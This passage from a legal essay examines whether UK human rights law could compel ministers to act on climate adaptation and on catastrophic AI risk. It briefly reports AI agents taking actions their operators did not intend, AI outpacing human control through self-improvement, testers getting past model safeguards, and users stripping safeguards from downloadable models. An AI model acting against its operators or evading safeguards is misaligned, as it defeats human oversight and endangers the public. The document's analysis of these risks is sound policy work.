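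In paragraph 552, the only one on adaptation, the Strasbourg judges said that states must also take measures against the most severe or imminent consequences of climate change. The government wanted Chamberlain to disregard it because the Swiss ruling had not depended on it. He refused, since the Grand Chamber often develops the law through such general statements. But he thought Strasbourg would give governments much more freedom over adaptation than over emissions, because there is no agreed international figure for adaptation, each country faces different dangers, and one country's failure to adapt does little harm to others. He expected Strasbourg to allow a wide margin in setting the aims and a wider one in choosing the policies.

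Like Bourne, he treated the committee's criticism as part of the system of scrutiny rather than proof that the system had failed. He found that ministers had not properly considered the programme's effects on equality before publishing it. But they had done so afterwards, and he held that a new decision would almost certainly be the same.

Strasbourg would probably take the same view of adaptation as he did. Oddly, that view gives a government the most freedom where nobody has agreed what protection would be adequate. People may need protection most in those cases, though a judge would also have the least to measure a policy against.

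### Were the two men victims?

Chamberlain did not have to decide whether Jordan and Paulley were victims, but his provisional remarks at paragraphs 153 and 154 are the most encouraging part of the judgment for claimants. He thought it might be very difficult to show that a missing emissions policy had directly affected one person, but that it might be easier to link a missing adaptation measure to its effect on a claimant. If the Convention required air conditioning in care homes for residents especially sensitive to heat, he would need a great deal of persuading that such a resident could not complain of its absence.

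The example works because it concerns one precaution for one identifiable person. A resident who won that case would get air conditioning without the court rewriting the national programme.

The Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal in March 2025, according to e-mc2.gr's *Two Britons to challenge UK's 'weak' response to climate crisis* (2025). In July, Friends of the Earth and the two men applied to Strasbourg. They allege breaches of the right to life, the right to respect for private and family life, and the right to property read with the ban on discrimination. The Climate Litigation Database's *Friends of the Earth and Others v. the United Kingdom* lists the case as pending.

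Jordan has already lost his home, which should make it easier for him to show that he is personally affected, but that loss fits Article 8 and the right to property better than Article 2. Paulley has the more plausible right-to-life complaint, but the judges may ask whether the air conditioning in his room already protects him. If the court accepts either man as a victim, he will apparently be the first individual to gain that status in a Strasbourg climate case.

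### Which obstacles are particular to climate law

Some of the reasons these claims failed depend on legislation and treaties that exist only for climate change. Others would apply to a claim about any danger to the whole population, including a claim about AI risk.

| Obstacle | Case | Would it apply to another shared danger? |
|---|---|---|
| The Climate Change Act already provided a framework | *Plan B Earth*, *Friends of the Earth* | Only if the government can point to a comparable system |
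| The claimants used a treaty outside UK law as their standard | *Plan B Earth* | Only if the new claimants do the same |
| States had agreed no figure for adequate protection | *Friends of the Earth* | Yes, unless there is an agreed standard for that danger |
| The policies involved complex economic and social choices | *Plan B Earth* | Yes |
| Judges could not assess the competing expert evidence | *Plan B Earth* | Yes, if the claim attacks policy as a whole |
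| The claimants were not exposed enough as individuals | *Plan B Earth*, *KlimaSeniorinnen* | Yes |

The first obstacle is the least certain to apply to claims over AI risk. Bourne and Chamberlain were considering an unusually complete statute, with a legal target, regular budgets and an independent adviser whose reports ministers must answer. A government without anything similar could not rely on the same defence. But it would not necessarily lose, because the judges in the care home case were satisfied with a general system for issuing guidance.

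Claimants would also lose some advantages. In the Swiss case, the court reduced the margin of appreciation because of scientific evidence and commitments that nearly every state had made. It allowed associations to sue because of the special features of climate change, and Chamberlain described that rule as specific to the field. A campaign group worried about a different danger would therefore need an individual claimant who is a victim.

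The "especially high" test for individuals is also formally limited to climate cases. But the judges adopted it because everyone could claim to be at risk from climate change, and a court would have the same reason to restrict claims about any other danger to everyone. Even under the ordinary rule, the claimant would have to show that a breach was likely to affect her personally.

Climate change affects people unequally, so a court can distinguish a care home resident who cannot tolerate heat from her neighbours, or a house on a crumbling cliff from one a mile inland. If a danger would kill people more or less regardless of their age, health or address, anyone would find it harder to show a special need for protection, however large the risk.

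## A claim that the government has failed to regulate dangerous AI

Anyone who sues over the risk of human extinction from AI would face the climate claimants' main difficulty, which is that everyone faces the same danger. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have brought or publicly threatened a right-to-life claim over the UK's regulation of advanced AI. The closest dispute is over a government consultation on children's online safety. According to MLex's *UK tech minister could face challenge over AI use* (2026), lawyers for two campaigners objected to the use of AI to process the responses, and to a privacy policy that let companies including Meta and Google receive people's data.

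Suppose a healthy woman of 30 with no special connection to AI applies for judicial review. She argues that ministers are breaching Article 2 because the UK has no adequate rules for AI systems that could kill everyone, including her.

### What a court would have before it

A claimant could cite plenty of official material. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*. It called the law "patchy and confused" and asked for an AI Bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. In a press notice, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, it added that regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block their release. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, has no statutory power, and developers deal with it voluntarily. The committee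 concentrated on equality, privacy and the right to a remedy. But it also discussed AI systems that ignore instructions and spread harm quickly, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*.

Two months later, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee dealt more directly with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found that the UK has no legislative framework for the safety of these models and listed ten gaps. For example, nobody has a legal right to examine a model before release, and no law requires developers to report incidents or lets the government halt a deployment. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* says the MPs want a bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator that could pause high-risk training. The MPs had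 heard that companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them.

The government has rejected two proposals that would go further. One is the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. Alex Sobel, who chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, introduced it in September. It would ban AI systems that could seriously damage UK security by neutralising or evading the authorities (Mondaq, *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, 2026). Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach. It is considering narrower measures on national security, according to Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent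 AI* (2026). Bills from backbenchers rarely become law without government support.

The other proposal came from Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who wanted to add an emergency "kill switch" to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026) reports the government's answer that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in the UK would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere. Officials said companies have a clear responsibility to develop their products safely.

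Ministers have nevertheless described the danger in strong terms. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) recounts that in 2023 Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, told the United Nations that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. On 7 September 2026 the AI minister, Narayan, told Parliament about several incidents that summer in which AI agents had taken consequential actions their operators did not intend (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). On 30 November Burnham said that the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point" (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). He meant that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, a process called recursive self-improvement.

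He was relying on *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, by the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026). The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes their warning that current safety techniques have significant limitations and that there is "no reliable evidence" they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

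Article 9 of the Bill of Rights 1689 would limit the claimant's use of the two committees' reports, because it prevents courts from questioning proceedings in Parliament. In 2008 the High Court held that a tribunal should not have relied on a select committee's opinion, because the other side could not contest it without asking a judge to say that the committee was wrong. The reports can therefore show that ministers received the criticism, but not that it was correct. The institute's letter is better evidence because it comes from the government's own experts and the government published it.

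### Section 6(6) and the failure to legislate

The most obvious claim, that ministers should have introduced an AI Bill by now, fails under section 6(6) of the Human Rights Act. That section excludes any failure to introduce a proposal for legislation in Parliament, lay one before it, or make primary legislation. Ministers therefore cannot breach the Act by delaying an AI Bill, opposing Sobel's or rejecting the kill switch.

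A court could not make a declaration of incompatibility, because there is no Act to declare incompatible. In *Re S* (2002), a case about children in care, Lord Nicholls said that a statute is not incompatible merely because it lacks a necessary provision.

Section 6(6) less clearly excludes a minister's failure to make regulations under an existing Act. Its second half mentions only primary legislation and remedial orders, so a refusal to make regulations can probably be challenged. But Parliament must approve many regulations in draft, and the government could argue that not laying a draft before Parliament is a failure to lay a proposal for legislation.

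The claimant needs to find a decision that ministers could take under the powers they already have:

| Existing power | What ministers could do | Difficulty for the claimant |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | Prohibit an activity, perhaps including the training or running of a model | An emergency must have occurred, be occurring or be about to occur, and the regulations lapse after 30 days |
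| National Security and Investment Act 2021 | Block the purchase of an AI company or its technology, or set conditions | It does not cover a company developing its own models |
| Planning decisions on data centres | Refuse permission or set conditions | Ministers must decide on planning grounds, and companies can build abroad |
| Contracts and partnership agreements with AI companies | Insist on safety testing in return | It affects only companies that want the government's business |

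The 2004 Act offers the most drastic power, but its condition that an emergency be "about to occur" is stricter than *Rabone*'s "present and continuing". A court could hardly require ministers to use a power whose conditions they reasonably thought were unmet. The option in the last row looks more promising because the government has signed partnership agreements with several leading developers and could ask for stronger terms without any action by Parliament.

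In practice, her lawyers would write to the minister asking him or her to use a specific power in a specific way. A refusal would give them a dated decision to challenge, which also helps with the three-month limit for judicial review.

Weak legislation also protects ministers from this kind of claim, because the Osman test only requires authorities to take steps within their powers. Lord Clement-Jones and the business committee both say that the government lacks adequate powers to stop a dangerous system. If they are right, ministers can answer an Article 2 claim by saying that the law did not let them act, and section 6(6) prevents the claimant from replying that they should have changed it.

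### Whether anyone is a victim

Extinction would affect the claimant personally, but no more than it would affect everyone else. In the first climate case, Mr Justice Bourne did not think a generalised risk to the global community was enough, and the Strasbourg court later required individuals to show intense personal exposure.

Strasbourg's older decisions about nuclear dangers resemble this claim more closely because they also involve a disputed and probably small chance of disaster. In 1995, residents of French Polynesia complained about France's plan to resume nuclear tests. In *Tauira v France*, the European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened complaints, held that they were not victims. They had to show in detail that poor precautions made harm sufficiently probable, and that the consequences were not too remote.

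In *Balmer-Schafroth v Switzerland* (1997), people living near a nuclear power station wanted a court to review its licence. They lost by twelve votes to eight because they had not shown that they faced a danger that was serious, specific and, "above all, imminent". Judge Pettiti, dissenting, asked whether local people had to be irradiated before they could seek a remedy. The case concerned access to a court rather than the right to life, but a government lawyer would cite it.

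His objection is stronger still for extinction, since no claimant, relative or judge would survive to bring or hear a case. Strasbourg has relaxed the rule where it would otherwise prevent anyone from suing. In *Klass v Germany* (1978), it let people challenge a secret surveillance law without proving that anyone had spied on them. The claimant could argue that she must likewise be allowed to challenge an extinction risk in advance, because nobody could do so afterwards. But the surveillance law already applied to the people in *Klass*, whereas her complaint is that there is no law. A judge would probably also say, as Bourne did about climate change, that voters and MPs can hold the government to account for its AI policy.

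She would do better to find someone who is particularly exposed. The National Cyber Security Centre has said Britain should prepare for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years, The Straits Times reports. A patient who depends on equipment that such an attack could disable has a more specific fear than the general public. But that claim would be about hospital cyber security, and winning it would do little to stop anyone from building a dangerous model.

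A campaign group would have to be a victim itself, because section 7 does not provide for representatives. Global Legal Action Network's *Climate justice case with Good Law Project* describes a new challenge to UK climate policy with three organisations as claimants. If the case reaches a hearing, it may test whether the courts will let an association sue under the Act. Even if they do, an AI group would have to persuade them to extend to AI a rule that the Strasbourg court devised for climate change.

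### Does the UK have a framework for dangerous AI?

The framework duty fits the claimant's complaint better than the operational duty, since she is objecting to the system and not to an official's failure to protect her. AI also has no equivalent of the Climate Change Act, so the government could not give the answer that defeated the claim in Plan B Earth and largely defeated the one in Friends of the Earth.

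The UK also has few of the rules that the Strasbourg court expects for a dangerous activity. A developer in the UK needs no licence to train or release a frontier model. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found insufficient controls on how companies contain their systems and use them internally before release. Supervision depends on the companies' consent. A claim over a chemical works regulated this way would be easy to establish.

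The government would reply that it has a system for regulating AI, though a scattered one. At least 13 regulators have responsibilities that touch on AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026). Criminal law and data protection law apply to AI as they do to other technology. The AI Security Institute's annual budget is roughly eight times that of its American counterpart, according to figures in the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

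More legislation is also coming. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* says the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill will bring data centres under cyber security rules and require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. In October ministers proposed an amendment to help the government learn how AI cyber incidents happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

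The courts may accept this, given how little they required in the care home case and *Maguire*. But the government's list mostly concerns how people use AI or protect computers against it. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that existing laws apply mainly once somebody deploys a system, and largely to its users rather than its designers. A system could become dangerous while still inside the company building it. The claimant can fairly say that the UK has no legal framework for that stage, which is a stronger complaint than saying that an existing framework works badly.

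Most of the missing regulation would need an Act of Parliament. A court could consider whether ministers should have issued better guidance, negotiated firmer agreements or used an existing power, but it could not hold under the Human Rights Act that they should have created a licensing system by statute. A UK court therefore largely cannot enforce the part of the framework duty that matters most to this claim.

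She would also have to answer the objection that UK rules can't control developers abroad. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee accepts that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models. In the Swiss climate case, the government similarly argued that one country's emissions make little difference. The Strasbourg judges replied that each state is responsible for its own share, and asked whether reasonable measures could have had a real prospect of reducing the harm. That reply relied partly on climate treaties that give every country a part in a common effort, and no such treaty exists for catastrophic AI risk. But UK rules would still affect one leading developer, Google DeepMind, because it has its headquarters in London.

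### What ministers know

A claimant who relies on the operational duty must show that the authorities knew or ought to have known of the risk. This looks like the easiest part of her claim, because the AI Security Institute is part of the government and its directors wrote to the prime minister. Burnham read their conclusion to MPs. The directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

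Yet the passages he read do not mention deaths. According to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, the directors wrote of "potentially significant consequences for harm". The omission matters because a written record of a risk of death best distinguishes *Traylor* from *Morahan*. Dowden spoke of extinction, but in a speech urging other countries to act rather than in an official assessment. The claimant's lawyers would ask whether departments hold a more explicit assessment. Public authorities have a duty of candour in judicial review, which requires them to explain the relevant facts and their reasoning fully, though the government might resist disclosing anything sensitive.

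A judge hearing her claim now would probably also call it premature. In the landfill case, the Court of Appeal refused to condemn a regulator that was still dealing with recent advice. Burnham received the institute's letter at the end of November 2026 and announced a Cabinet committee on AI within days. He wants the G20 countries to agree an AI safety compact in November 2027, but accepts that the world cannot wait until then to act. If a year went by with more such letters and no new safeguards, ministers would find it much harder to say that they were still considering the advice.

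### A 10 per cent chance of extinction

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he personally thought the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade was greater than 10 per cent. If a judge accepted a figure of exactly 10 per cent, it would fall within *Rabone*'s range of 5 to 20 per cent, but Dr Caplan's figures in that case covered three days, and Hubinger's covers ten years.

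If the chance is the same every day, it builds up like this:

| Period | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| Two days | 0.006 per cent |
| Three months | 0.3 per cent |
| One year | 1 per cent |
| Five years | 5 per cent |
| Ten years | 10 per cent |

The claimant's risk would be about 1 in 17,000 over two days, the length of Melanie Rabone's leave. Dr Caplan's lowest figure, 5 per cent, is more than 800 times that. But the claimant's risk would also reach 5 per cent if measured over five years. No court has fixed a minimum percentage or the period over which to measure the risk, so each side would argue for the period that suits its case.

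The government would argue for a short period, because ministers can reconsider the question next month or next year and need not count deaths that might happen in 2035. The claimant would answer that the period should depend on when the authority can still prevent the harm. Melanie's risk lasted two days because she was then due back on the ward, where staff could have reassessed her. If a company trains a system that nobody can control, there may be no later opportunity to prevent the harm. The claimant could cite *Traylor*, in which the judge gave weight to the possibility that the trust would have no later opportunity to act. A court taking this approach would count all the danger that follows from today's failure to act, except any that ministers could still prevent later. This is a sensible way to choose the period, but no judge has adopted it, and applying it to AI would require guessing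 when the last opportunity will come.

Even a risk of 1 per cent a year is more than ten times the chance that a healthy 30-year-old in the UK will die of any cause in a year. Many people would call it substantial, and it comfortably passes the looser standard of a risk that is not fanciful. An even spread across the decade is also unrealistic. If the danger depends on systems that companies have yet to build, most of it may fall late in the decade, which would put the present risk below 1 per cent. It could come sooner if LBC's *UK 'ill-euipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI* is a guide to what the industry expects. The article reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that within six to 12 months AI might be able to take over the entire internet.

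The claimant is helped by the fact that extinction would kill everyone, because her own risk of death is then as high as the risk of the disaster. Usually it is much lower. If AI had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that killed a million people in the UK, a typical resident's risk of dying in it would be only about 0.14 per cent. If the catastrophe were extinction, the risk would be the full 10 per cent. A climate claimant of her age could not make this argument. The argument does not solve the AI claimant's problem with victim status, because her risk, though large, is the same as everyone else's.

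### Whose estimate?

The harder question is whether a judge would accept Hubinger's figure. Druzin and colleagues think there is a legal duty to act, but acknowledge that there is no scientific consensus and that most experts who warn of extinction do not call it highly probable. They cite a 2022 survey of language technology researchers, more than a third of whom thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

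In the same year, the median AI expert in a Forecasting Research Institute tournament put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent. Forecasters with a record of accuracy put it at about 0.4 per cent, or roughly 0.005 per cent a year, some 200 times lower than Hubinger's estimate. Those forecasts predate ChatGPT and are now badly out of date, but they show how widely careful people can disagree.

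Mr Justice Simon doubted that percentages helped in predicting one patient's suicide, even though psychiatrists could check theirs against national figures. No such figures exist for human extinction, so a judge could not resolve the experts' disagreement by counting past cases. Judicial review also seldom allows lawyers to cross-examine experts. Mr Justice Bourne was reluctant to choose between experts on climate change, and a judge would have even more reason to be reluctant in a claim over AI risk.

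*Rabone* suggests a way round this, because Lord Dyson also relied on the experts' agreement that Melanie needed protection. AI experts who disagree about the odds may still agree that the public needs protection. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes Amodei's proposals of 30 November, which include compulsory risk assessments and a government power to block unsafe models. He made them although he believes AI can be built safely and opposes a pause. The AI Security Institute's doubts about current safety techniques also suggest that the public needs protection.

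This is the claimant's best argument that the risk is real. It isn't conclusive, because AI safety has no settled professional standards comparable to those psychiatry has for protecting suicidal patients. Experts might also want precautions against a danger they consider remote, because the harm would be so terrible.

### Is the danger here already?

The claimant must also show that the risk is already "present and continuing".

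The claimant would say the danger has begun because companies are already doing the work that creates it. They are using AI to build their next models, and the institute's directors think this is accelerating. The directors also wrote that recursive self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". According to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, they warned that signs of it may appear only once it is under way. If so, waiting for clearer evidence could mean waiting too long. She could also cite the Turkish rubbish tip case, Mathew Richards's landfill case and *Traylor*, in which judges found an immediate risk although the harm was months, years or even decades away.

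The government would say these cases all began with something dangerous that already existed, such as methane in a tip, gas in a child's lungs or a man with a history of psychosis and threats. No one has shown that a system capable of killing everyone exists yet. The directors themselves were writing about "substantially more capable systems". For the harm to occur, companies would have to build such a system, it would have to act against people's interests, the safeguards would have to fail, and people would have to be unable to stop it afterwards. In *Morahan*, a danger that depended on the patient returning to drugs was not enough, even though the drugs were available.

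The judge's hypothetical terrorist bomb in *Traylor* helps the claimant in one respect, because the bomb may not have been built when the police hear of it. But somebody already intends to set it off, whereas AI developers do not intend a catastrophe and many are trying to prevent one. A closer comparison might be a company assembling a new type of reactor that its own engineers think could explode. Before the company loads the fuel, most people would say the danger lies in the future, but they might still be alarmed if it could load the fuel without telling anyone.

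On the evidence available in December 2026, the government has the stronger argument about extinction. The claimant can show that a dangerous process is under way, but not that it already puts her life at risk. Her case would be stronger if the institute concluded that a company was about to start a process it could not stop. The government's argument is weaker if the claim is about people misusing models that companies have already released, because that danger does not depend on a future system.

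### The precautionary argument

Druzin and colleagues try to avoid the problem of proof. They start from the precautionary principle, which holds that if an activity might cause serious or irreversible harm, scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying preventive measures. They argue that this has become a general principle of international law and covers threats to humanity's existence. They say that the principle, combined with the right to life, requires states to regulate AI now, even though nobody knows how likely extinction is.

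In *Tătar v Romania* (2009), a case about cyanide from a gold mine, the Strasbourg court relied on the precautionary principle in finding that Romania had breached Article 8 by failing to assess the danger properly. The United Nations Human Rights Committee has also told states to pay due regard to the precautionary approach when protecting life from environmental harm. A precautionary argument about AI therefore has some legal support. It is also attractive in itself, because a government that waited for proof of an extinction risk might not get it until it was too late to act.

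The precautionary principle guides how a state should act under uncertainty, but it does not turn a remote risk into the substantial one that a UK court requires under the *Osman* test. Druzin and colleagues stress that the chance of extinction is generally agreed to be above zero, but the same is true of an asteroid strike, and *Rabone* excludes risks that are merely remote or fanciful. The principle therefore adds little to a claim under the operational duty. It is more useful under the framework duty, where a court could treat precaution as a reason to expect some system for assessing AI dangers before anyone can measure them.

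Even there, it leaves the government many choices. Ministers could say that testing models, preparing a Cabinet committee's advice and seeking a G20 agreement are precautions. The claimant would have to explain why precaution requires a licence or a shutdown power instead. Druzin and colleagues also write mainly about what states owe under international law, so their argument would meet the same objection as Plan B Earth's use of the Paris Agreement. It is a much better argument for a treaty or an AI Bill than a ground for judicial review.

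### The rule against outrunning Strasbourg

Even a sympathetic judge would have to follow *R (AB) v Secretary of State for Justice* (2021). AB was 15 when staff at Feltham young offender institution kept him alone in his cell for most of the day over several weeks. He asked the Supreme Court to hold that solitary confinement of a child always breaches Article 3, the ban on torture and on inhuman or degrading treatment. The justices unanimously declined because the European Court of Human Rights had never laid down such a rule.

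Lord Reed explained that Parliament passed the Human Rights Act so that people could enforce in UK courts the rights they could already enforce in Strasbourg, not to let UK judges create more generous ones. Judges may apply existing principles to new facts and try to anticipate what Strasbourg would decide, but they should not normally establish a new principle of Convention law.

Under that rule, the operational duty claim would almost certainly fail. No Strasbourg decision has applied the duty to a country's entire population, and the High Court refused to apply it even to care home residents. The framework claim is more arguable, because Strasbourg has long said that the framework duty can cover any activity in which lives may be at stake. A judge could treat AI development as a new example of a dangerous activity. But the Swiss climate ruling requires a "real and imminent" risk before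 Article 2 applies to such activities, and Strasbourg was discussing climate change when it relaxed that requirement for irreversible harm.

If the claimant lost, she could complain to the Strasbourg court. Section 6(6) would not apply there, because the Convention binds the state as a whole, including Parliament. The judges could therefore examine the lack of an AI Act directly. She would still have to show that she was a victim.

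## A claim over a specific AI system or a specific warning

Someone who sues over the risk of human extinction has to persuade a judge that a danger to everyone is a danger to her in particular. A widow suing over her husband's death does not, because close relatives can sue after a death. She can also base her claim on one warning that officials received, so the judge need not assess the whole of AI policy. Three hypothetical cases show how much these advantages help.

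The Osman test applies to all of these claims. *Van Colle* is the best guide to how judges decide what officials should have made of the evidence at the time, and *Rabone* gives the current meaning of "real" and "immediate". The two decisions don't conflict in law, but a judge who reads the facts as Lord Bingham did in *Van Colle* may reject a claim that seems to satisfy Lord Dyson's definitions in *Rabone*.

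### Ministers ignore a warning about a released model

In January an American company releases a new AI model. In February the AI Security Institute tells ministers in writing that the model gives untrained people serious help in preparing an attack that could kill many people, and that its safeguards are easy to get past. Ministers read the warning and do nothing. In September a man who relied on the model kills 40 people in an English city, and the widow of one of them sues the government.

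Ministers could hardly deny that they knew. The Institute is part of the government, and in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) it said it had so far shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. According to the government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, the findings will inform policy decisions. In *Osman* the police could rely on a psychiatrist who had found no mental illness, whereas here the government's own experts gave the warning.

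They raised it about a model, though, not about an attacker. The Institute can test how much a person could do with a model's help, but the tests don't reveal how many people want to kill. Whether the risk was "real" depends on both.

### How much help current models give

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with hands-on laboratory work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked without guidance on five tasks that together model the making of a virus. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either leading AI models and the internet, or the internet alone. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

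That result, which a government lawyer would probably cite first, is weaker than it looks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. So few participants succeeded that the study had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks and generally got further through the procedures. Pooling the data, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

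The models are also out of date. They were the best that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI offered in mid-2025, about a year and a half ago, and they ran without the usual safety filters. The researchers warn against treating the result as a worst case. But they gave the participants a fully equipped laboratory and its materials, which an attacker would have to obtain.

The AI Security Institute has reported larger effects on written tasks. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), which covers models released up to October 2025, non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for a sensitive laboratory procedure, compared with people who had only the internet. The Institute also said that beginners can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI's help, but it gave no figures and did not say how people without AI had done. Its testers got past the safeguards of every system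 they tried. This took an expert 10 minutes for one system and more than seven hours for another released six months later.

The Institute's biology findings from October 2026 are narrower. The Institute tested whether developers can make downloadable biological models safer by leaving dangerous material out of their training data. The method worked, but further training may undo its effect.

Developers have published more recent assessments of their own general-purpose models. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated the model as reaching its lower threshold for chemical and biological risk, which covers non-novel weapons. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that judgment but doubted that such tests would predict a sudden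 jump in ability.

These findings don't establish how likely an attack is, because nobody knows how many people would try one or how many of those would fail. But they suggest that a minister in this position could not dismiss the Institute's warning by citing the 2025 trial, which involved weaker models.

### Whose risk counts

Suppose ministers should have understood the warning to mean a 10 per cent chance of such an attack within a year. If the attack killed 40 people, the average UK resident's risk of being killed would be about 1 in 17 million. No court would call that substantial. The widow therefore has to argue that the relevant risk is the 10 per cent chance of an attack, whoever the victims are.

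The Strasbourg court has accepted something similar where officials knew roughly where an attack would happen. *Tagayeva v Russia* (2017) concerned the 2004 siege of a school in Beslan, in which more than 300 people died. Officials had known at least several days ahead that a group planned to attack a school in the area around 1 September. The court found a real and immediate risk to the people who might be there, although nobody had identified them individually. *Sarjantson* took the same approach to people on one street. Neither decision covers an attack that could happen anywhere in the country.

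A judge following *Van Colle* might go through the evidence piece by piece. A careful trial had found no clear effect, the company had some safeguards, and no intelligence pointed to an attacker or a target. The judge might conclude that ministers could reasonably have thought the chance of anyone trying this and succeeding was remote. If the judge also required the risk to be "imminent", Lord Hope's word, the claim would fail on that point alone, because no attack was about to happen in February.

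*Rabone*'s wording helps the widow more. The danger was present from the day the company released the model and continued until the attack, so it was immediate even though seven months passed after the warning. The danger also came from a model that already existed, whereas the main weakness of the extinction claim was that it depended on a system companies have yet to build. It is less certain that the danger was real. Her best argument is that the government's own specialists considered the help serious, much as the psychiatrists in *Rabone* agreed that Melanie needed protection.

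The widow would probably lose on either approach, because the government is unlikely to have owed her husband the operational duty. It had not taken charge of his safety, and he was no more vulnerable than anyone else in the city. The danger was exceptional, which is one of Lord Dyson's factors. But the High Court declined to extend the duty even to all care home residents, and her claim needs a duty owed to the whole public.

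Somebody who sued before the attack would have a better claim in ordinary public law. A minister who reads an expert warning about mass deaths and never considers what to do about it has made much the same mistake as the Health Secretary did over patients without symptoms. The court could order the minister to take the decision properly. Such an order would be little use to the widow after the attack, and an irrational decision does not by itself entitle anyone to damages.

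### What ministers could do about a foreign developer

If the duty did apply, the widow would have to name a reasonable step within the government's powers. At a February hearing of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, transcribed in *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), Baroness Chakrabarti asked the AI minister, Narayan, which regulators could block a system before deployment. His only example was the rules on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. He said other regulators mostly check compliance after release.

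For a model already on the market, the Online Safety Act 2023 is the most useful law. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a foreign company that breaks the Act's rules if people in the UK use its service, and can ask a court to cut off access. Narayan told the committee that the Act covers chatbots that search the web live or let users interact with one another, but leaves out some others. Westminster Brief quotes a minister as later saying that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets the government extend the Online Safety Act to those too.

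Ministers who had that power and never used it would have to explain why. But the rules concern illegal content, and scientific help can be dangerous without being illegal. Ministers would also need Parliament's approval for the regulations, as de Wolfe explains in *Lords vote will make it illegal to supply AI chatbots*. In the same debate, the Home Office minister Lord Hanson opposed a new offence of supplying chatbots that help terrorists, partly because it would apply only to companies based in the UK.

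Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the government tabled a clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in October that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere, require them to test their models, and penalise those that refuse. A developer could count as a critical supplier if an energy company or a data centre uses its model. Smith objects that Parliament had little time to examine the clause, and that friction of this kind already delays the release of some models in the UK.

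The widow could not rely on the clause unless it was in force when ministers received the warning. Even then, a power meant to keep essential services running may not cover a model that helps someone plan a killing. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported in September that ministers were also exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security. That suggests they did not think their existing powers were enough.

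Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes the proposed kill switch as a power to close data centres. That power would do little about a model running on servers in America. If the developer has let people download the model, even blocking its website achieves little. The Institute says users can cheaply remove such a model's safeguards, and the developer cannot fix copies it no longer controls.

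She would do better to rely on steps ministers could have taken without any power over the company. They could have asked it to fix the safeguards, passed the finding to the American government, and warned the police, hospitals and suppliers of dangerous materials. Some of these steps resemble what the government now does. It plans to spend £100 million on a national laboratory that will use AI to detect and track biological threats, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), Narayan told companies "do not release the system" if they cannot adequately control the risks.

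The Environment Agency defended itself in the landfill case by listing everything it had done. Ministers who had not even telephoned the company could not do the same. The widow would still have to show that a call or a warning would have given her husband a substantial chance of survival, which would be difficult if the attacker had already downloaded what he needed.

### Police ignore a warning about a named attacker

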